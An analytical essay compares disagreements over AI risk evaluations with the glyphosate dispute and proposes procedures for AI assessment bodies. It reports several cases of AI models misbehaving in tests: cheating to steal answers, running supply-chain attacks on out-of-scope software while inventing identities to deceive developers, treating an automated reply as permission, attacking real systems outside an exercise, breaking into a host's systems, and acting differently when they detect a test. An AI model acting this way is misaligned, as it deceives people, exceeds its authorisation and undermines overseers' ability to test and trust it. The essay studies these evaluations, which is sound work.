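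The estimates are so far apart partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. To use invented numbers, suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and two out of five 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points, plotted against the logarithm of task length, crosses 50% at about 8.5 hours. If the testers rescore one failed long task as a success, the crossing moves to about 50 hours. If they rescore two, the success rate is 80% at both lengths and the curve never falls to 50%. METR's real suite has many more tasks, which makes the curve more stable, but the estimate becomes unstable in the same way near the upper end.

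Choosing between these scores resembles choosing between a trend test and a pairwise test. METR chose its standard method before it tested Sol, and EFSA likewise defended its pairwise tests on the ground that they had been chosen in advance. METR's method is also sensible for learning whether Sol can do a day or two of programming, since stealing an answer doesn't require that skill. Someone worried about models that evade restrictions has good reason to care about the cheating itself, but the 270-hour score doesn't measure that danger either, because task lengths are based on how long people take to solve the tasks honestly.

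The comparison with glyphosate fails in one important respect, because METR published all three scores itself and considered none of them robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its verdict therefore did not depend on the scoring rule, whereas the verdicts of IARC and the EU assessors depended on which statistical test they trusted.

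### The model or its harness

A language model needs software, called a harness, to describe a computer game to it and carry out its moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores, published on the same day, for OpenAI's September 2026 model, each with a different harness. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

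| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra's score varied by 45 percentage points depending on how much reasoning it did, but with the adapter the score barely changed. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

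OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. When Astra came out, many news outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

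An assessor of "GPT-6 Astra" has to choose a harness to test it with, much as an assessor of glyphosate had to choose between pure glyphosate and the formulated products. The choice matters more for Astra. By Benbrook's count, formulations damaged DNA in published tests only somewhat more often than pure glyphosate did, while changing the harness raised Astra's score by at least 36 points at every level of effort. Pure glyphosate also has no AI equivalent, because a model can't play the games without some harness.

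ARC Prize avoided the confusion that EFSA and IARC ran into. It tested Astra with both the standard harness and the adapter, and labelled each result. It explained that it uses the harness to compare models and the adapter to see how well a model performs with its developer's own tools. It also said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence, the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

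### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models score well on written biology tests, and many researchers worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of those tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

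| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The AI group did no better on the main outcome, which only nine people achieved. For growing cells, the result depends on whether the analysis includes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

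A reader could take this trial as evidence that AI gives novices little help, or as too small to tell. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The first Agricultural Health Study report had the same problem. The pooled estimate makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, but Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

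Anthropic had already acted on other evidence in May 2025, a month before the trial began, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models trial participants could use, with its safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off.

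Official testers have also drawn more worrying conclusions than the trial's main result suggests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute found in December 2025 that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were bringing advanced laboratory skills within reach of laypeople.

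Written tests are roughly comparable to the cell studies in the glyphosate dispute, since they show a way in which harm could happen. The trial is closer to the studies of farmers. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests and the trial might give different results because experts write the questions in many benchmarks, while novices may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers.

But IARC and EFSA had both kinds of evidence when they disagreed, while Anthropic made its decision before the trial produced any data. The company's and the researchers' conclusions were also compatible. Anthropic needed only a credible possibility of serious harm to justify a precaution, and a trial that could easily have missed a doubling of the odds doesn't rule that out.

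Field data have raised a similar dispute about programming. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. The company records are better evidence of everyday usefulness than a benchmark, but they include only what the companies chose to publish, and Naam notes that Anthropic has released less than OpenAI.

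### Tests with the safeguards off

OpenAI and AISI published opposite rankings of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, Sol, in September 2026. At Astra's launch, OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows users' intentions. OpenAI had built a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

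On 28 September, AISI published the results of a simulated security test that checked whether the models would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

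AISI had switched off the classifiers that are supposed to block this behaviour in the public product. Its account therefore differs from OpenAI's partly because AISI measured a hazard while OpenAI described the risk from the model that customers use. The same distinction explained only part of the glyphosate disagreement. OpenAI's figure of 48% for Sol also came from a test without production safeguards, so both tests measured what the models would do if nothing stopped them. But the tests put the models in different situations, which can change whether a model behaves well or badly.

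The scoring of AISI's test can also be disputed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A critic could blame the reply for some of the attacks. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had rewritten the instructions to limit the test to listed, local systems.

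On 9 September, before AISI published, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, to add the caveat that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Another AISI test illustrates the distinction between hazard and risk more clearly. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed. Sol failed in all of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of successful runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

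AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had no security team to respond to an attack, and a setup error put the models further inside it than AISI had intended. These conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. But a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, which is reasonable because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. JMPR's finding on glyphosate in food and IARC's classification were compatible in much the same way, but in the Zero Energy case both agencies explained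 the distinction from the start.

Unlike feeding glyphosate to caged rats, testing AI can also cause harm outside the experiment. In July 2026 AISI gave agents (models that act on their own) live internet access and switched off their cyber classifiers, a setup it says does not reflect how the public uses such models. Some agents went after real systems outside the exercise. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events AISI identified involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The programmer Simon Willison was not surprised by the outcome, given the setup, but was more surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. His objection limits what the incident shows about ordinary use, but some agents did attack unauthorised targets.

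### Evidence that only the developer can release

AI has a gap in access like the one between IARC and the regulators, because developers use some models internally without releasing them. METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models unusually closely between August and October 2026. Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, and thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

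Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because METR could include newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, there were three of these, all trained since July. The difference is small compared with the interval, but it could affect how people read the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that treats the findings as alarming, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

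Greater access to company data does not inherently lead reviewers to conclusions that favour the company. The regulators assessing glyphosate had access to more company data than IARC did and were more reassured, but at Anthropic the outsiders with more data became more concerned.

The public still can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Most pesticide manufacturers would have a weaker reason to withhold data on rat tumours, since publishing the data doesn't make the pesticide more dangerous. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI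 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that members of METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence, so another group might have interpreted it differently.

METR has also used its access to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks from automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers objected to a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Their rejection of the company's argument did not mean they had concluded that the risk was high.

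EU law obliges pesticide manufacturers to submit their studies, but METR depends on invitations. It evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to NDTV, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations but receives free access to the models. METR is therefore more independent than the panels Monsanto paid for, but less independent than a regulator that can demand documents.

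### No opposite official verdicts so far

No two official bodies are publicly known to have issued opposite formal verdicts on the same AI system or risk. The disagreements over Astra and over Anthropic's February report each involved a developer and one outside evaluator. AISI and the NCSC both examined the Zero Energy results but agreed on what they meant.

This absence is weak evidence that official bodies would agree. AISI published success rates and caveats for Astra, but did not place it in a category, like Group 2A, that another body could contradict. Government testers also often work with developers while a system is still changing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from both governments helped the company find and fix weaknesses. If a developer fixes a fault that one body found before a second body tests the system, their results may differ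 without either having made a mistake.

### Why the comparison with a weedkiller is limited

The glyphosate molecule never changes, so assessors could still use a 1983 mouse study more than thirty years later. AI results go out of date much faster. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it on its first attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models during the eight-week biology trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them. By the time the researchers published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old.

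AI research also has no equivalent of the Agricultural Health Study. Current models are too new for a cohort study to have followed their users for decades, and there is no obvious counterpart to a cancer registry for harms as varied as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Assessors therefore have to rely more on short experiments and incidents. Incidents are a poor substitute for a cohort because they show little about how often a system is used safely. They can still improve the tests. AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it assess Astra, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved problem.

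A pesticide manufacturer can change a formulation, but it can't make the glyphosate molecule harmless. AI developers can retrain a model, add filters or restrict who may use it. OpenAI, for example, concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework, then set out the safeguards it would need against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. A test done before such changes may describe the model accurately but give a misleading picture of the product. If someone steals the model or finds a way around its safeguards, however, the test with the filters off becomes the more relevant one.

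Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply-chain results, and METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Toxicologists never had this problem, because rats can't recognise an experiment and change their response to it. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour. It said that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since a clean result could mean either that the model is safe or that it has learned to avoid detection.

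AI assessors can repeat many experiments quickly, which is a large advantage. A long-term rodent study takes about two years, while the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Toxicologists can't redo the 1983 study with the same mice on a different diet, but AI testers who disagree about a harness or an ambiguous instruction can often run both versions, if the developer still gives them access to the same model.

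## Procedures that could keep AI assessment bodies from talking past each other

AI testers who disagree can often rerun an experiment, but a rerun settles little if they are asking different questions or if only one of them can use the model. At least six bodies now assess the risks of advanced AI. They differ in the questions they ask, the evidence they can get and whether they have to explain their disagreements.

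### The bodies and their mandates

Governments launched the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks the most capable ones pose and how people can manage those risks. Nominees of more than 30 countries and organisations commented on the draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers controlled the content. The report uses evidence published before December 2025. Under the founding rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers must explain where and why experts disagree.

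The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution gives them no right to confidential evidence and does not mention disagreements among experts or with other bodies. But the panel's July report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes documenting scientific disagreements as part of its mandate. The panel's *FAQ* adds that it is not a regulator and that the UN does not approve its findings. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to two in February 2026, with the United States voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

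These two groups review other people's research, as IARC does. The UK's AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR run their own tests on models, and all three depend on developers' cooperation. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that CAISI's predecessor obtained early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in August 2024 through agreements that were not legally binding.

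AISI's access to models has also depended on the US government. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The US government reversed course in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

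The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations of the models.

| Body | Question | Confidential evidence | How it conveys strength of evidence | Duty to explain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | What can general-purpose AI do, what new risks does it pose and how can people manage them? | Relies on published evidence | In words, risk by risk | Among experts, under its 2024 rules |
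| UN panel | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | No right to any | In words, after broad consensus | Among scientists, by its own account |
| AISI | What can a model do, and how could people misuse it? | Early access by agreement | Success rates with caveats | None known |
| CAISI | What can a model do, and what safety risks does it pose? | Early access by agreement | Test results | None known |
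| EU AI Office | Do developers comply with the AI Act? | Can demand it | Legal criteria | None known |
| METR | How capable is a model, and does its developer's risk argument hold up? | By invitation | Estimates with intervals, and written judgement | None, though it publishes its reasons |

### Agreeing on the question, the evidence and the rules

The glyphosate dispute suggests six procedures for AI assessment bodies. Applying them to AI means generalizing from a single case, so their benefits are less certain than the effort they would take.

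Before it has any results, each body could publish its question and describe what it will assess. For AI, the description would name the model version, harness, tools, safeguards and expected users. EFSA and IARC disagreed over how much the difference between glyphosate and its formulations mattered. If each had listed in advance which experiments would count towards a verdict on the pure chemical, readers could have checked for themselves.

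The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI holds that assessors must evaluate a deployed system with its tools, environment and users, while AISI has tested models with some safeguards off. Both kinds of test are useful, but they assess different things, so their verdicts are not interchangeable. Even shared terms can cause confusion. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses, and note that the EU's AI Act uses the phrase for risks of large-scale harm from particular models. Two bodies could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether a model poses a systemic risk. However, fixing the question early can exclude something important, as happened when EPA's staff left formulations for later. Bodies would need to be free to widen the question, provided they recorded when and why.

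A shared register would list every relevant study, which bodies had used it and why others had left it out. EPA learned that it lacked some rodent studies only after its committee had classified glyphosate, and a register could have revealed the gap earlier. The register would also show whether a body left out a study because it appeared too late or because the body judged it to be poor. For example, the randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory appeared in February 2026, the same month as the Safety Report but after the report's cut-off.

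Confidential tests are harder to list. The register could give the tester, date and model version but leave out details that would help an attacker or competitor. Developers might still refuse to take part, and someone would have to keep the list up to date.

Incident reports could supply some of the entries, but they leave out tests in which nothing went wrong. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a letter in which 400 scientists called for a body to register and publish serious AI safety incidents. According to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, the US government's new AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents.

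Bodies could also decide before testing what the main outcome is, how many times they will run the test and how they will score ambiguous cases. This prevents them from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. It also makes them consider what they could conclude from a test with no failures. If a model breaks out of its test environment in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing no breakouts in 100 independent runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. Ten clean runs rule out only rates above about 26%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300, so two bodies could both report "no breakouts" with very different grounds for confidence.

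A rule chosen in advance can still be bad, as the pairwise tests on rodent tumours showed. A model may also cheat in a way nobody expected. METR handled this by publishing its standard score for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the alternatives, although readers then had three very different numbers to interpret.

### Ratings and authorship

If bodies publish a rating for each kind of evidence separately from the verdict, outsiders can find where two assessments diverge. IARC and the EU assessors both said how strong they considered the animal studies, so readers can swap one judgement for the other and see how the verdict changes. The NIEHS team dropped its planned ratings in 2026, and commentators then cited its papers in support of both sides.

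AI assessment bodies could separately rate capability tests, tests of safeguards and evidence from actual use. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base "uneven". They find robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. The UN panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Separate ratings would distinguish written tests from laboratory trials, which have suggested different conclusions, while the panel's summary does not separate them.

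Ratings can also mislead, as IARC's use of "limited" did, and they are hard to keep independent when assessors use one kind of evidence to judge whether another is plausible.

Assessment bodies need to disclose how a text was written as well as its authors' finances. A list of financial interests would not have revealed that BfR reused the applicants' wording or that Heydens commented on a draft. Each body could publish who drafted each chapter, which companies commented and what the writers changed in response. Bengio and colleagues already name their writers and the companies that reviewed the draft.

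The UN panel's members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* argues for itemised disclosure for each member. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed.

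Such ties do not make the panel's findings wrong, and a ban on industry scientists would exclude people who know the systems well. The United Nations University (2025) recommends drawing on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. Naming an assessment's authors can also expose them to pressure. Monsanto's law firm wrote to members of IARC's glyphosate panel after their meeting, and scientists who assess AI could receive similar letters.

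### A sample statement of disagreement

The sixth procedure is a joint statement of disagreement, which EU law already requires in some disputes between EU agencies. The Safety Report and the UN panel could issue one on loss of control. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. In September the UN panel published a brief on AI agents that, during testing by OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions that could lead to loss of control had now occurred together in a real system.

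The following sample is an illustration, and neither body has agreed to it.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "loss of control" | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system |
| What it assessed | The most capable general-purpose systems | The agents in the OpenAI test, alongside wider research |
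| Latest evidence | Published before December 2025 | The breach in summer 2026 |
| Finding | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | A misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together |
| Outlook | Systems are improving in relevant areas | Severe loss of control is neither predicted nor ruled out |

- We agree that AI systems are getting better at finding loopholes, and that this makes them harder to test or control.
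- We have not settled whether the breach shows that current systems could cause loss of control in the stricter sense used by the Safety Report.
- We also need to know how far training, rather than poor security, explains what the agents did. Testers could put the same agents in a securely isolated copy of the environment, count their attempts to break out, and repeat the test with models trained differently.

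Most of the apparent contradiction comes from the definitions and the dates. The breach happened after the Safety Report's cut-off, and it does not meet the report's definition because OpenAI's agents did not stay beyond anyone's control.

The role of training is a real scientific dispute. The UN panel's "default interpretation" is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Infostart reports that Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner, did not sign the scientists' letter because he considers recent incidents mainly engineering failures. Poor security does not explain why the agents tried to get out, though it can explain how they succeeded. The panel's concern would be better supported if the agents kept trying in a secure environment and models trained differently did not.

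A joint statement takes time to write, and either body can refuse to sign or bargain over the wording until little of substance is left. If one body refuses, the other could publish its own version and invite a reply.

### The case for several rival bodies

Bodies that adopt the same methods may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weak evidence, as it was in the later reviews of glyphosate. Independent bodies are more likely to catch an error, but together they also raise more false alarms. If three independent bodies each have a 20% chance of calling a safe system dangerous, at least one will do so 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and in nearly all those cases at least one of the others will disagree. Competent assessors would therefore often contradict each other, so a split alone does not show that one of them has behaved badly.

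Most of the procedures above standardise how bodies describe their work but let them choose their own tests. The exception is shared statistical rules, which would require every body to use the same method. Each body could instead fix and publish its own rules before testing, which would prevent it from choosing rules to suit its results.

The existing reviews are less separate than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report as a source. When the two agree, their conclusions therefore do not count as independent findings.

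Some governments and commentators want more uniformity. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI, according to LBC. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) argues that countries need a technical consensus before they can commit globally to protecting people from AI. Some agreement on the facts helps, but governments can often take precautions without agreeing on a verdict, as the EU did when it banned POEA from glyphosate products.

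Requiring consensus can also hide dissent. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Tech Policy Press objects that the resulting report smooths over the disagreements it was supposed to document. This requirement can suppress a well-founded warning as easily as a well-founded reassurance. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the interim version of the first Safety Report, often refrained from stating confident views because scientists had not reached a consensus.

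The rules for the first report partly addressed this by letting members of the advisory panel have their dissent recorded in footnotes or an appendix. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested similar footnotes, with a two-thirds vote to approve the annual report if consensus failed. The scientific panel that advises the EU AI Office may reveal less about its members' views. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the panel's voting rules to include a silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Readers of such a decision could not tell how many members had actively supported it.

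Published dissent can also help a company argue that the science is unsettled, and a company can pay for more of it, as Monsanto did with its expert panels. Assessment bodies could require dissenters to name the study or step in the reasoning they reject. Readers could then check the objection itself instead of judging it by the dissenter's reputation.

IARC is a poor template for AI assessment in several respects. It classifies agents that may stay the same for decades, and its categories do not measure the size of a risk. Its rule against unpublished data would exclude much of what METR saw at Anthropic, so a panel that followed the rule would be among the last to learn about the most capable models. AI bodies could adopt IARC's separate ratings without this rule, and each verdict could apply to a named model version and lapse when the developer changed the model or its safeguards. Because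 new models appear every few months, assessors would then spend much of their time renewing verdicts.

Faster work usually means less checking. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years over each round of assessments, which gives reviewers time to scrutinise the drafts. The UN's AI panel reports every year and can issue thematic briefs in between, with less scrutiny. It released its brief on the Hugging Face breach in an advance, unedited version. Even a brief written that quickly could include a page stating the question it addresses, the evidence it leaves out and any dissent among members.
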